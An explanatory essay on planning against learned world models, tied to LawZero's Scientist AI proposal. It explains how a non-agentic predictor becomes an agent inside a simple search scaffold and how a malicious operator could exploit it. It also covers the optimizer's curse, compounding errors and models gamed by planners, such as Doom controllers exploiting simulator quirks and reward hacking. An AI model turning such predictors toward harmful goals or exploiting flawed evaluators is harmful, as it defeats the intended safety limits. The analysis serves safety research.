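# Planning against a learned world model: prediction errors, calibrated uncertainty and misuse

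## How can a predictor that takes no actions be used for planning?

A world model is a learned model that predicts what follows from a situation and an action. For example, it might predict a field's harvest from its soil, sowing date and watering schedule. A planner is any procedure that searches over plans and keeps those that score best under a model. Planners use world models because testing a plan in a model can take a fraction of a second, while testing it in a field takes a season. However, the planner's choices are unreliable where the model is wrong.

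World models have recently gained a role in AI safety. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit whose scientific director is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wants to build a very capable AI system that only predicts and never acts. The system would have no goals of its own, but some of its users may have bad ones, so it matters how much a pure predictor could help someone find a plan.

### The vocabulary of planning and prediction

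Suppose an agricultural station wants a plot of wheat to yield at least seven tonnes per hectare. A planner can search over plans or policies. A plan is a fixed list of steps, such as sowing on 10 April, leaving 12 centimetres between rows and watering twice in May. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each situation, such as "water whenever soil moisture falls below 20 per cent".

The value of a plan is how well it serves the goal, measured here by the chance that the plot reaches seven tonnes. The predicted value is the model's estimate of that chance, and the true value is the chance in the real field. If the model predicts 0.8 but only three in ten such plots would succeed, the true value is 0.3. Model exploitation means choosing a plan because the model overrates it in this way.

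Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge, so more evidence could reduce it. A farmer may not know how a crop variety will do on clay because nobody has grown it there, and a trial would resolve much of that uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness that remains however much anyone learns, such as whether a hailstorm will hit in July. A predicted probability of 0.5 can reflect either kind, and the number alone is not enough to tell which.

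A predictor is calibrated if a share p of the claims it gives probability p turn out to be true. Of a hundred plots scored at 0.7, about seventy should reach the target. Calibration is a property of a set of claims, so it depends on which claims are in the set. A calibrated predictor is also not necessarily useful. One that gives every plot the regional success rate is calibrated across the region but does not help in choosing between plots.

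A prior is the set of probabilities that someone starts with, and the posterior is the set they get by updating the prior on data with Bayes' rule. Suppose the station has two theories of its poor harvests, lack of water and lack of nitrogen, and gives each a prior of 0.5. Last year's results were four times as likely under the water theory, so the posterior is 0.8 for water and 0.2 for nitrogen. To score a plan of extra watering, a Bayesian averages the two theories' predictions, weighted by the posterior. If the plan works with probability 0.9 under the water theory and 0.2 under the nitrogen theory, its overall probability of working is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. Someone who used only the more probable theory would have predicted 0.9.

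### The Scientist AI proposal

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) worry that AI agents that learn by imitating people or earning rewards will pick up goals that nobody chose for them. They divide agency into three "pillars": intelligence (the ability to acquire and use knowledge), affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). They argue that dangerous agency needs all three. Their alternative, the Scientist AI, would keep the intelligence, remove the goals and limit the affordances to outputting probabilities.

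In the 2025 design, one component generates causal theories that explain the data, and another answers questions by averaging over those theories. There, "world model" refers only to the theory generator, but in the broader sense used above it covers both components. A theory's prior weight falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to write it down.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give the proposal a formal shape. Its core is the Scientist AI Predictor, or Q. A query consists of a statement y and a context x, and the Predictor returns Q(y | x), an estimate of the posterior probability

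Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ),

where P₀ is the prior and Dₙ a fixed dataset of n observations. In the example that opens LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the output is 0.05.

Two features of the training are meant to keep the Predictor from acquiring goals. First, LawZero would rewrite the training text so that most of it records who claimed what, leaving the Predictor to infer whether each claim is true. The Predictor would then treat an ambitious or deceitful sentence as evidence about its author and have no reason to imitate it. Second, the training signal would never depend on what happens in the world after the Predictor answers, a condition called consequence invariance. Both features are still proposals. The 2026 paper sets out requirements for the rewriting step but no finished algorithm, and Fornasiere, Richardson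 and colleagues describe the work as under way in *The Scientist AI*.

The Predictor can still answer questions about consequences. Fornasiere and colleagues would like it to answer, for example, whether a spacecraft will reach orbit, whether a drug will treat a lung disease, or whether a policy will lower carbon emissions. These questions are about the effects of interventions, which can differ from the correlations in past data. Farmers may water most where the soil is driest, so heavy watering can go with poor harvests in the records even though watering helps. Researchers on causality write do(a) for carrying out a, as opposed to observing that a happened. Bengio and colleagues require that the Predictor answer such questions about its own released predictions, and suggest teaching it the notation on examples drawn from causal models. A planner needs this ability because it must compare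 possible actions.

The design's Explainer proposes statements that might explain a query, not plans. If anyone wants the system to pursue a goal, the design would place that pursuit in the scaffold, which is ordinary, auditable software around the Predictor.

### The propose-and-score loop

The scaffold for a crop trial could be very short. The numbers here are invented.

1. The station writes its goal as a statement y that is either true or false at harvest, "plot 14 yields at least seven tonnes per hectare", and assembles the context x from soil tests, weather records and a list of available seed.
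2. A proposal model, meaning a separate system that generates candidate plans, writes 200 of them. An ordinary language model would do.
3. For each plan a, the code asks the Predictor for Q(y | x, do(a)). Most answers come back near 0.1 and a few near 0.4.
4. The code sorts the plans by score, keeps the top ten and discards the rest.
5. The proposal model receives the ten survivors with their scores and writes 200 variants, with an earlier sowing here and a different row spacing there. The code returns to step 3 and stops when the scores no longer rise.

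After fifty rounds the Predictor has answered ten thousand questions, and the best plan stands at 0.85. The station sows it. In symbols, the loop has found

a* = argmax Q(y | x, do(a)), with a ranging over every plan that the proposal model wrote.

Each query is a question of fact, not a request for advice, and the answer would be the same for someone who hoped that the plot would fail. If the sort in step 4 were reversed, the code would use the same predictions to pick the worst plan. The proposal model does not have to be reliable, because a bad suggestion uses up only one query. Fornasiere and colleagues divide the work in the same way in their own design, where a free-ranging generator proposes ideas and a neutral estimator checks them. They trace this division to a tradition in computer science that pairs powerful, untrusted provers with limited, trustworthy verifiers.

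The loop changes the query distribution, which is how often the Predictor gets each possible question. If a station asked about its usual practices, its questions would stay close to plans that many farms have tried. In the loop, the questions focus more and more on whatever scored well in the round before, so by round fifty they may be about combinations that no farm has ever used.

### Where the agency sits

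This loop is an agent by the 2025 paper's test. The Predictor and the proposal model supply the intelligence, and the station's staff, or a machine that sows and waters, supply the affordances. The line of code that sorts the plans encodes a preference for some outcomes over others, and without it the loop would produce only a table of probabilities. Bengio and colleagues add that pursuing a goal requires persistent state. The running list of best plans provides that state, while the Predictor itself keeps no record between queries.

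The designers of Scientist AI warned in 2025 that a user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal, then carrying out the answers through outside software. If the user also fed new observations back in, the combined system would gain awareness of its situation. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues note that a whole system may be "agentic even if the Predictor Q is not".

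Fornasiere and colleagues also concede that the system "could still be misused" and want access restricted. They are optimistic that a safe public interface might need only two constraints: users may ask only in the factual register, and they may not ask how agents behave. The crop loop satisfies both, because its ten thousand queries are about whether a harvest follows from a set of steps, not what an expert agronomist would do. To stop a harmful version of the loop, LawZero would have to rely on a guardrail, a check that withholds an output when its predicted contribution to harm is too high.

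Bengio and colleagues (2025) contrast a chess program, which prefers winning to losing, with a classifier trained only to fit its observations, which in their view prefers nothing. One commenter on the paper objected that anyone could train a classifier to grade chess moves by quality, and that it would be a chess player only because somebody labels its outputs "moves". We therefore learn little about a system from the fact that it looks non-agentic from some angle.

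A defender of the design replied that powerful agents are worrying because their outputs have been selected to bring about certain outcomes, even when people try to prevent them. An ideal predictor's outputs, on this view, are selected for accuracy, regardless of how the reader uses them. The reply seems right about hidden goals, since a Predictor with no goal for the harvest will not distort its numbers to get a plan adopted. But it doesn't address the risk from a user who already has a goal. That user can relabel the predictions as scores with one line of code, and sorting plans by those scores is useful only because the predictions are undistorted.

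### What LawZero's guarantees cover

The main theorem of the 2026 paper bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one whose use behind a guardrail would raise the odds of a specified harm beyond a set threshold. The bound is the product of two factors. The first is the largest share of dangerous Predictors, before training, in any group with similar training loss, and the second is how much training can increase that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that the product is small because serious harm would take many false reassurances that fit together, and nothing in training rewards that. As an illustration, they consider a harm that needs ten thousand separate misjudgements, each with a chance of one in a hundred. If the misjudgements were independent, the chance of all of them occurring would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰, though the theorem does not assume independence.

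A malicious operator can do harm without misjudgements of this kind, because the search in the loop works best with a Predictor that makes no errors. Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude misuse by people who deliberately put an honest Predictor to harmful ends. They also exclude harms from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and the safety of agentic scaffolds built on top of the Predictor. They write in the abstract that their guarantees "do not preclude" its use inside an agentic system. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, repeats these exclusions for a general audience and adds that the organisation is currently researching agentic extensions.

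"Honest" here means calibrated, fair and non-strategic, and an honest Predictor can still be mistaken in two ways. First, with limited computing power, Q can differ from the posterior Pₙ. The accuracy guarantee covers only this gap, and it holds for most queries from a given distribution, not for every query. Second, the posterior can differ from the world if the data are thin, the prior is poor or none of the available theories is right, and more computing power doesn't fix this.

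### Does prediction error protect anyone?

The list of exclusions includes both honest mistakes and deliberate misuse, but the Predictor's mistakes also make misuse harder. If the winning plan scored 0.85 only because the Predictor was wrong about it, an operator who trusts that score will spend a season on a plan that fails, whether the goal is good or bad. The natural limit is the hindrance these errors create for an attacker.

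Bengio and colleagues described the underlying problem in 2025, without considering an attacker. Maximum likelihood, the usual way to train probabilistic models, can produce a model that is fully confident in one explanation when several fit the data equally well. Optimising against such a model can then find "false treasures" that exist in the model but not in reality. Their remedy is a proper Bayesian treatment of epistemic uncertainty. They want it for safety, because a guardrail that estimates harm overconfidently would work poorly. The same improvement would also be available to a malicious operator with access to the Predictor.

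How much that operator would gain is less clear. Calibrated uncertainty might remove the natural limit, because plans with little evidence behind them would lose their inflated scores and the winner of the search would work about as often as predicted. Or it might only narrow the search to the well-supported region, the set of plans whose outcomes a model can predict reliably from the available evidence. Scores within that region would be dependable, but every plan outside it would get a low or noncommittal score, including new plans that would have worked. The station would then find the best way to grow wheat that existing agronomy supports, rather than discover an unheard-of one.

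## Why do the best-scoring plans tend to fall where the model is wrong?

A planner keeps only the plans with the highest scores, and overrated plans are more common among those than in the full set. This is true even when the model underrates plans as often as it overrates them, so that its errors cancel out across all plans.

### How selection favours overrated plans

Write the score that a model gives a plan as

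score = true value + error,

where the error is positive if the model overrates the plan and negative if it underrates the plan. A high score can come from a good plan, a large positive error or some of each, and the planner has only the total to go by. The plan at the top of a long ranking therefore tends to have a positive error. Plans with negative errors are just as numerous, but they drop down the ranking and nobody tries them.

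Picking the higher-scoring plan favors overestimates even when there are only two plans. Suppose both plans are worth 0, and the model independently adds or subtracts 1 from each with equal probability. Each score is right on average, but the higher score is 1 unless both errors are negative, which happens a quarter of the time. The higher score therefore averages 0.5.

The same holds for any number of plans and any true values. If each score is right on average, then

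average of the highest score ≥ value of the best plan ≥ average value of the chosen plan.

The left-hand inequality is a case of Jensen's inequality, which here means that the average of a maximum is at least the maximum of the averages. The right-hand one holds because no plan is worth more than the best plan. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) applies Jensen's inequality in this way to data-driven decisions in general, and relates the bias to overfitting, where a model fits its training data better than new data. The effect is usually called the optimizer's curse, a term Smith and Winkler introduced in 2006.

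### Familiar and unfamiliar plans

Overrating a plan does not always lead to a bad choice. If the errors were equally spread for every plan, the winner's score would be too high, but the winner would still be the best bet. The planner is more likely to choose badly when the model is much less reliable about some plans than others.

Suppose a planner has 1,000 plans. Half are familiar, meaning close to what many farms have tried, and half are unfamiliar. The true values follow a standard normal distribution in both groups, so neither group is better on average. The model's errors are also normal with mean 0 in both groups, but their standard deviation is 0.2 for familiar plans and 2 for unfamiliar ones.

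The variances of true value and error add, so the scores have a variance of 1 + 0.04 = 1.04 among familiar plans and 1 + 4 = 5 among unfamiliar ones. The highest of 500 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.04. Multiplying 3.04 by the standard deviation of each group's scores gives that group's expected best score.

True values account for 1/1.04, or 96 per cent, of the variance in scores among familiar plans and 1/5, or 20 per cent, among unfamiliar ones. With normal distributions, a plan's expected true value is its score multiplied by the share for its group, and this applies to the winner too.

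| | Familiar plans | Unfamiliar plans |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the errors | 0.2 | 2 |
| Standard deviation of the scores | 1.02 | 2.24 |
| Expected score of the top plan | 3.10 | 6.79 |
| Expected true value of the top plan | 2.98 | 1.36 |
| Expected overrating | 0.12 | 5.43 |

A planner that compares raw scores chooses the unfamiliar plan. That plan is predicted to score 6.79 but actually scores 1.36, while an alternative would have scored 2.98. Unfamiliar plans come out on top because the model's errors on them vary more, so the largest overestimates are among them. This happens even though the model has no bias towards unfamiliar plans and they are no worse on average. A planner that discounted each score according to its reliability would rank the same plans differently.

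On average, about 40 of the unfamiliar plans outscore the best familiar one. If these numbers held for the scaffold in the crop trial, all ten plans kept after the first round would be unfamiliar, and the proposal model would base its next 200 variants on them. The search would move away from familiar plans after one round, even though they made up half of its first suggestions.

The same problem arises when a firm tests many versions of a product in randomised experiments and launches the winner. *Valuing Winners* (2026) separates the error in the winner's estimated value from regret, the loss from not picking the best option. In the example above, the chosen plan's score is 5.43 too high. The best of the 1,000 plans is worth about 3.24, so the regret is about 1.88. An attacker who knows about the optimizer's curse can lower their expectations for the winner, but this doesn't give them a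 better plan unless they also know which scores to distrust.

A longer search finds a better plan but overrates it more. With ten unfamiliar plans, the top one would score about 3.44 and have a true value of 0.69, an overrating of 2.75, while with 10,000 it would score about 8.61 and have a true value of 1.72, an overrating of 6.89. This relatively mild result depends on the errors being normally distributed. If the model occasionally makes enormous errors, the top plan is the one with the largest error, and its true value is close to that of a plan picked at random.

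The natural limit is therefore a handicap, and how much it hinders an attacker depends on the model's errors. Even the naive planner's choice, at 1.36, beats about nine in ten of the available plans. The limit therefore has little effect on an attacker who needs only a better-than-average plan, but a large effect on one who needs an exceptional plan.

### Why errors are larger away from the data

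The model makes larger errors on unfamiliar plans because the data constrain it less there. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) reviews methods that learn a policy from only a fixed set of past records. These methods must predict the results of actions that differ from the recorded ones, since a policy that only repeated past behaviour could not improve on it. But most machine learning tools rely on the assumption that new cases will resemble the training data. Levine and colleagues call this mismatch distributional shift, and they trace it partly to the maximisation itself, which pushes the policy towards whatever the model rates highly.

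In ordinary reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, this problem partly corrects itself. A policy that relies on a false prediction fails when the system tries it, and the failure becomes new training data. A planner that works only inside a model gets no such feedback, however many plans it considers. The Scientist AI Predictor gets none during a search either, because its posterior rests on a fixed dataset. To correct its mistakes, an operator has to run trials in the real world.

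Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report the same pattern from their work with physical robots. In their experience, planning with a learned model succeeds when the data cover a particularly broad range of states and actions. If the data are narrower, they recommend collecting more wherever the planner has exploited the model, then retraining it. These lessons come from several projects rather than a controlled comparison, but they fit the selection argument, because broad data leave fewer regions where the model's errors are large enough to make a plan score best.

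### How errors grow over many steps

So far, each plan has had a single error, but most plans have many steps, and planners often predict them one at a time. A one-step model takes a state and an action and returns the next state. To look 20 steps ahead, the planner feeds each predicted state back into the model to predict the next one. In *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019) warn that small one-step errors can grow until the long-range prediction is unacceptably inaccurate.

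How fast they grow depends on the system. Let ε be the largest error that the model can add in one step, and let L be the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which one step can stretch the gap between two states. The error after t + 1 steps is then at most L times the error after t steps, plus ε. Adding this up over H steps gives

error after H steps ≤ ε(Lᴴ − 1)/(L − 1).

For large H this grows like εLᴴ/(L − 1), which is the form that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives.

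For example, suppose a model predicts the leaf area of young wheat week by week, with an error of up to 0.01 each week. Bigger plants catch more light, so the difference in leaf area between two plots might grow by a fifth every week, making L = 1.2. After 20 weeks, the model's error could reach 1.87. If differences stayed the same size, the error could reach only 0.20, and if they shrank by a fifth each week, it could never exceed 0.05. Compounding is therefore a much more serious problem in systems that amplify small differences than in systems that damp them.

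Ibarz and colleagues note that a robot's predicted and real paths can quickly diverge after a contact event, even if the one-step error is small. For example, a gripper that is two millimetres off may knock a cup over instead of grasping it. Every later prediction would then start from the wrong state, with the cup still upright.

Asadi and colleagues propose a multi-step model, which directly predicts the outcome of a whole sequence of actions. They report that it estimates values more efficiently than a one-step model and leads to better choices of action. The Predictor in the crop trial also makes a single prediction about the harvest for each plan, so its errors need not compound in the way described above. But direct predictions have to come from data on whole plans, which are scarcer than data on single steps. If a plan has ten steps with ten options each, there are ten billion possible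 plans, and each option could be common in the records even if almost none of the combinations has occurred.

### How plans drift away from the data

The compounding formula assumes that the one-step error never exceeds ε, but the error is usually larger in states that the training data do not cover. In a long plan, a mistake can lead to such a state, where the next mistake is more likely.

Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a policy that learns to imitate an expert. The policy makes a mistake with probability ε in states like those in its training data. At each of H steps, a mistake may take it into an unfamiliar state, where it may keep making mistakes until the end. The best possible upper bound on the expected number of mistakes therefore grows with H²ε. If the policy could also learn the right actions for the states it reaches itself, the bound would grow only with Hε. With 100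 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, H²ε is 10 and Hε is 0.1.

For planning with a learned model, Levine and colleagues give a bound that follows work by Janner and colleagues from 2019. Let J(π) be the true value of a policy π, and Ĵ(π) its value according to the model. Then

J(π) ≥ Ĵ(π) − [2γr(εₘ + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ)² + 4rε_π/(1 − γ)].

Here r is the largest possible reward per step, and γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still count. The model's error on the recorded behaviour is εₘ, and ε_π measures how far the new policy departs from that behaviour.

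Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, so no policy can be worth more than 10, and suppose εₘ is 0.01. If the new policy copies the recorded behaviour exactly, the bracket comes to 1.8, so the model's estimate is at most 1.8 too high. If the policy differs from the recorded behaviour about 5 per cent of the time, the bracket comes to 21.8, which is more than any policy could be worth, so the bound guarantees nothing. The model's accuracy on past behaviour therefore gives almost no assurance about a policy that departs from it even modestly. Such a policy may still succeed, because the bound covers the worst case.

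Drift and selection also reinforce each other. A long plan can go outside the training data at many points, and each departure may raise or lower the predicted outcome. A planner that compares whole sequences keeps those whose departures happened to raise it.

### From model bias to model exploitation

Control researchers noticed these failures long before they had their current name. In *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning* (1996), Schneider simulated a cart with a pole balanced on top. The task was to move the cart to a target as quickly as possible without dropping the pole. A simple linear controller could do this from 10 units away, but inefficiently. Schneider used this controller to collect 50 data points near the target, fitted a more flexible model to them, and computed the best policy assuming the model was correct.

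The new policy worked from a distance of 12 but dropped the pole when the cart started further out, because the best path under the model went far outside the range of pole angles and speeds in the data. Schneider was disappointed that a more flexible model had helped so little, and suspected that this was common. Data from a cautious controller cover only a narrow range of behaviour, and safely collecting a wider range is difficult.

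*PILCO* (Deisenroth and Rasmussen, 2011) calls the problem model bias, meaning the built-in assumption that a learned model resembles the real environment closely enough. It illustrates this with several curves that all pass through the same few data points but disagree elsewhere. A method that picks one curve makes essentially arbitrary predictions away from the data, with full confidence. PILCO instead keeps a probability distribution over the curves and plans with that.

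In the best-known example, from *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained neural networks to imitate a scene from the video game *Doom* in which monsters shoot fireballs at the player. They then trained a small controller entirely inside the imitation. In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting during some runs and put out their fireballs in others. Neither trick worked in the real game. The conference version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), adds that policies trained in one version of the imitation usually got a perfect score there but did worse than random play in the real game.

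Ha and Schmidhuber blamed states "away from the training distribution", and Schneider had found the same with the cart. The fireball case shows more clearly that a planner can exploit a model's errors without using any information about where they are. The controller was tiny, and the training method tried variations and kept the best. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of such cases, describes the agent as optimising against the quirks of a neural network.

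According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty and colleagues, 2026), the phrase "model exploitation" became standard only after this work and the 2019 paper by Janner and colleagues. Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite Schneider for an earlier use of "exploit", but his title refers to exploiting the model's uncertainty estimates to keep the policy away from regions with little data.

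Bhamidipaty and colleagues also list similar problems in other fields. Robot controllers designed in simulation often rely on differences between the simulated and the real physics. In economics, the Lucas critique of 1976 is that a policy based on an estimated model of the economy can fail, even if the model was accurate before anyone acted on it, because people change their behaviour in response to the policy.

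### A theorem about reversed rankings

The arguments so far concern how much a model overrates a plan. Bhamidipaty and colleagues instead ask whether a model ranks plans correctly. They work with Markov decision processes, in which a system moves between states, each action changes the probabilities of the next state, and each step earns a reward. A transition model gives those probabilities, and the planner uses an approximation of the environment's true transition model.

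Write J_T(π) for the value of policy π under transition model T. Two models T and T′ are exploitable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

In other words, the models rank the two policies in opposite orders. Bhamidipaty and colleagues adapted this definition from work by Skalse and colleagues (2022) on reward hacking, where a system scores well on a stand-in for its designers' goal without achieving the goal. The original definition compares two reward functions in one environment. The adapted version keeps the reward function fixed and compares two environments.

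The main result is that any two models are exploitable if three conditions hold: neither model gives every policy the same value, the two models don't rank all the policies identically, and the set of policies contains an open subset. A policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. The set contains an open subset if it includes some policy along with every policy obtained by a sufficiently small change to its probabilities.

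So an imperfect model avoids reversals on such a set only if it ranks every policy correctly or gives them all the same value. Restricting the search to the set of all policies whose value is within some tolerance of the best, or to those that are almost deterministic, doesn't help, because the theorem also holds for these sets.

### Why agreement in one place is not enough

The proof uses the gradient of each model's valuation, which is the direction in which a small change to the policy raises the valuation fastest. If the model's gradient and the true gradient point in different directions, some small change to the policy will raise the model's valuation but lower the true value.

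Suppose a watering policy consists of two numbers, the chance of watering on a dry day and the chance of watering on a damp day. In reality, an extra percentage point on dry days adds 3 units of value, and one on damp days adds 1. In the model, each adds 2. If we lower the dry-day chance by one point and raise the damp-day chance by two, the model predicts a change of −2 + 4 = +2, but the real change is −3 + 2 = −1. The old and new policies are a reversed pair, because the model ranks the new one higher when it is actually worse.

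This construction fails only if the two gradients point in the same direction at every policy in the open subset where neither is zero. For that case, Bhamidipaty and colleagues use the fact that a policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities, so the values in any small region determine the values everywhere. If the gradients point in the same direction throughout one small region, they do so across all policies, and the two models rank every policy in the same order. A model therefore can't rank policies perfectly in a small region around familiar practice while misranking them elsewhere.

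The theorem is compatible with the idea of a well-supported region because it covers reversals of any size. A model can be accurate enough on familiar plans that its reversals there are too small to matter.

### How far ahead a planner can safely look

To separate small reversals from large ones, Bhamidipaty and colleagues add a tolerance ε, unrelated to the one-step error above. Two models are ε-exploitable if some policy scores more than ε higher than another under one model and more than ε lower under the other. The model error δ is the total variation distance between the two models' predictions of the next state, at the state and action where they differ most. This distance is 0 when the predictions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

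If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the models cannot be ε-exploitable on any set of policies as long as the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most

H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]/2.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues call this the safe horizon. With ε = 1, the formula becomes 1 + 1/√δ. A model error of 0.01 then allows an effective horizon of 11, and an error of 0.0001 allows 101. Making the model a hundred times more accurate therefore lets the planner look only about nine times as far ahead. In 2015, Jiang and colleagues similarly showed that a planner should use a shorter horizon when data are scarce.

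The proof rests on a known limit on how much one policy's value can differ between two models. Write h for the effective horizon. The limit is

B = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ).

With h = 11 and δ = 0.01, it is 11 − 11/1.1 = 1. For the models to rank two policies in opposite orders, each model by a margin of more than ε, their valuations must differ by more than 2ε in total across the two policies. They can differ by at most B on each policy, so such a reversal is impossible if B ≤ ε.

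This limit cannot be tightened without further assumptions, because some pairs of models reach it exactly. For example, suppose a machine gives a reward of 1 for each step it runs and has two buttons, one safe and one that has a probability δ of permanently breaking the machine. The model is correct except that it swaps the two buttons. A planner using this model would press the dangerous button at every step, and over a long horizon it would lose much more than the model's tiny one-step error suggests.

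A learned model's safe horizon may be much shorter than the numbers above suggest. A model with an average error of 0.01 on its training data can have a much larger δ, because δ is the worst-case error over all states and actions, including those that nobody has recorded. If the model is completely wrong about even one of these, δ is 1 and the safe horizon for ε = 1 is only 2. The guarantee therefore requires a bound on the model's error everywhere the planner might search, which is hardest to obtain for unfamiliar plans.

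### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't imply that reversals are large. Bhamidipaty and colleagues consider small, rare reversals unlikely to be a safety concern in practice. They compared their limits with actual reversals in four examples, each with three states and an effective horizon of 10. In two examples, there were no reversals among the policies they examined. In the other two, the largest reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, and the corresponding limits were 8.79 and 8.52. The larger reversal came from the pair of models with the smaller model error, δ, so δ alone is a poor guide to the size of the reversal.

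The theorem also does not imply that a planner will find the reversals. It guarantees that some pair of policies is in the wrong order, but mostly the top of the ranking matters for planning. One of the paper's own counterexamples has two states and two actions, and in each state one of the actions earns a reward of 1. A policy that always takes the rewarded action gets the full reward at every step, whatever the transitions are. Every model therefore ranks this policy as the best, even a model that misranks many others. We still need the selection argument to explain why a search should end up with overrated plans.

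Short lists of plans can also avoid reversals. The crop trial's scaffold compares 200 plans in each round, and a finite list contains no open subset. In the same counterexample, Bhamidipaty and colleagues restrict the choice to three policies and show that every possible model ranks them correctly. They know of no general conditions that determine which lists have reversals, and doubt that simple ones exist. If the plans on a list differ greatly in value, a moderately accurate model may well rank them correctly.

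Finally, the results cover only systems with finitely many states and actions, in which the planner can observe the state. Soil moisture varies continuously, and a farmer cannot see most of what happens around the roots. Bhamidipaty and colleagues leave continuous and partly hidden systems to future work, so the theorem does not strictly apply to a wheat field or to most physical settings where an attacker would have to carry out a plan.

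## How large is the gap between predicted and real results in experiments?

Researchers measure this gap by having a planner choose a plan using a learned model, carrying out the plan, and comparing the actual result with the predicted one. The best-documented measurements come from video games and simulated robots, where trials are easy to run and the "real" environment is also a program. In one recent experiment, the chosen plans achieved about a ninth of the progress that the model predicted. In other experiments, the actual results were slightly better than predicted.

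### Two early measurements

Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 *Doom* experiment used networks that are now long out of date, but it included a remedy that people still discuss. The score was the number of time steps the player survived, and an average of 750 counted as solving the game. The world model had learned from recordings of a player that moved at random.

To address this, they made the imitation more random. At each step the model gives a probability distribution over what might come next, and the program draws one continuation from it. A setting called the temperature controls how often it draws an unlikely one. In a noisier game, a trick that stops the monsters from shooting works in some draws and fails in others, so it no longer earns a reliable score, while dodging fireballs still does.

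At a temperature of 1.15, the best controller in *World Models* survived for an average of 959 steps over 1,024 runs of the imitation, and 1,092 steps over 100 runs of the real game. The conference version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, gives 918 for the imitation. The controller therefore survived 14 to 19 per cent longer in the real game than in the imitation, although single runs varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 556 steps. The controllers that did worse than random play in the real game had trained in a much less random version of the imitation.

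The noise makes the simulated game harder than the real one, so the predicted score is too low. With enough noise, the fireballs would follow no pattern that a controller could learn. The method is also crude, because the same temperature applies where the model is accurate and where it is not.

*Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (Boney, Di Palo and colleagues, 2019) studied planners that improve a sequence of actions over many iterations. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) cites a case from that work in which the true return, or total reward, fell as planning went on while the predicted return stayed high. To correct this, Boney and colleagues used a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to remove noise added to examples. They trained it on the same recorded movements as the world model, so it could steer the planner back towards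 similar movements. They report that this improved planning, both for planners that follow the model's gradients and for planners that only compare samples.

### Experiments with little or no gap

The main contrary result is in *When to Trust Your Model* (2019). Janner, Fu and colleagues trained simulated robots with a method that picks a state the robot has actually been in, simulates a few steps from there, and repeats this many times. It never runs the model from the beginning of a task to the end. On Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to hop forward, the simulated stretches grew from one step to 15 during training.

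Janner and colleagues then plotted the trained policy's return under the model against its return in the real environment and found the two "highly correlated". They concluded that a policy may not exploit the model at all if the simulated stretches are short enough. On their other tasks, too, the model tended to underestimate the real return. But their robots acted in the real environment throughout training, and the model was continually updated with the results, so errors that a policy exploited were unlikely to last.

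Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, report a similar result for a planner that replans at every step. They compared predicted and actual returns on Acrobot Swingup, in which a motor at the middle joint of a two-part pendulum must swing it upright. Over three training runs with ten test episodes each, the differences were "quite small". They suggest that the short planning horizon and constant replanning kept the differences small. This version of their planner had no penalty for uncertain predictions, so such a penalty cannot explain the result.

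The search was also very light. The planner considered five candidate plans, improved each once and looked 15 steps ahead, which takes 75 model evaluations per decision. An older planner in the same comparison used 120,000. A planner that considers so few plans has little chance of finding one that the model badly overrates, so the small gap on this one task is weak evidence about heavier searches.

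### Longer searches that end in worse plans

Tian and colleagues looked for Boney's pattern in three recent latent world models, which predict a compressed description of the next camera image instead of the image itself. The planner receives a picture of the goal and searches for actions whose predicted outcome resembles it. The plan's predicted cost is the remaining distance between that outcome and the goal.

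The main planner they tested works much like the loop in the crop trial. It samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, samples 300 more around those, and repeats this for 30 rounds. Researchers usually execute only the final plan, but Tian and colleagues executed the current plan after every round to see whether the search was still making progress.

In a task called Wall, an agent has to get through a door between two rooms. The success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 rounds, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. The planner had found working plans and then replaced them with failing ones that had a lower predicted cost. The table shows the results for Wall, for moving a cube with a robot arm (Cube) and for a second navigation task (TwoRoom).

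| | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate at the best round | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Success rate after 30 rounds | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Share of solved problems that the final plan fails | 52% | 16% | 7% |
| Success rate after 30 rounds with the round-trip check | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

Tian and colleagues compare the failing plans to adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised to make a classifier confidently wrong. Of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, seven lost between 14 and 68 per cent of the problems they had solved at some point. The other six lost at most 8 per cent, and two lost none.

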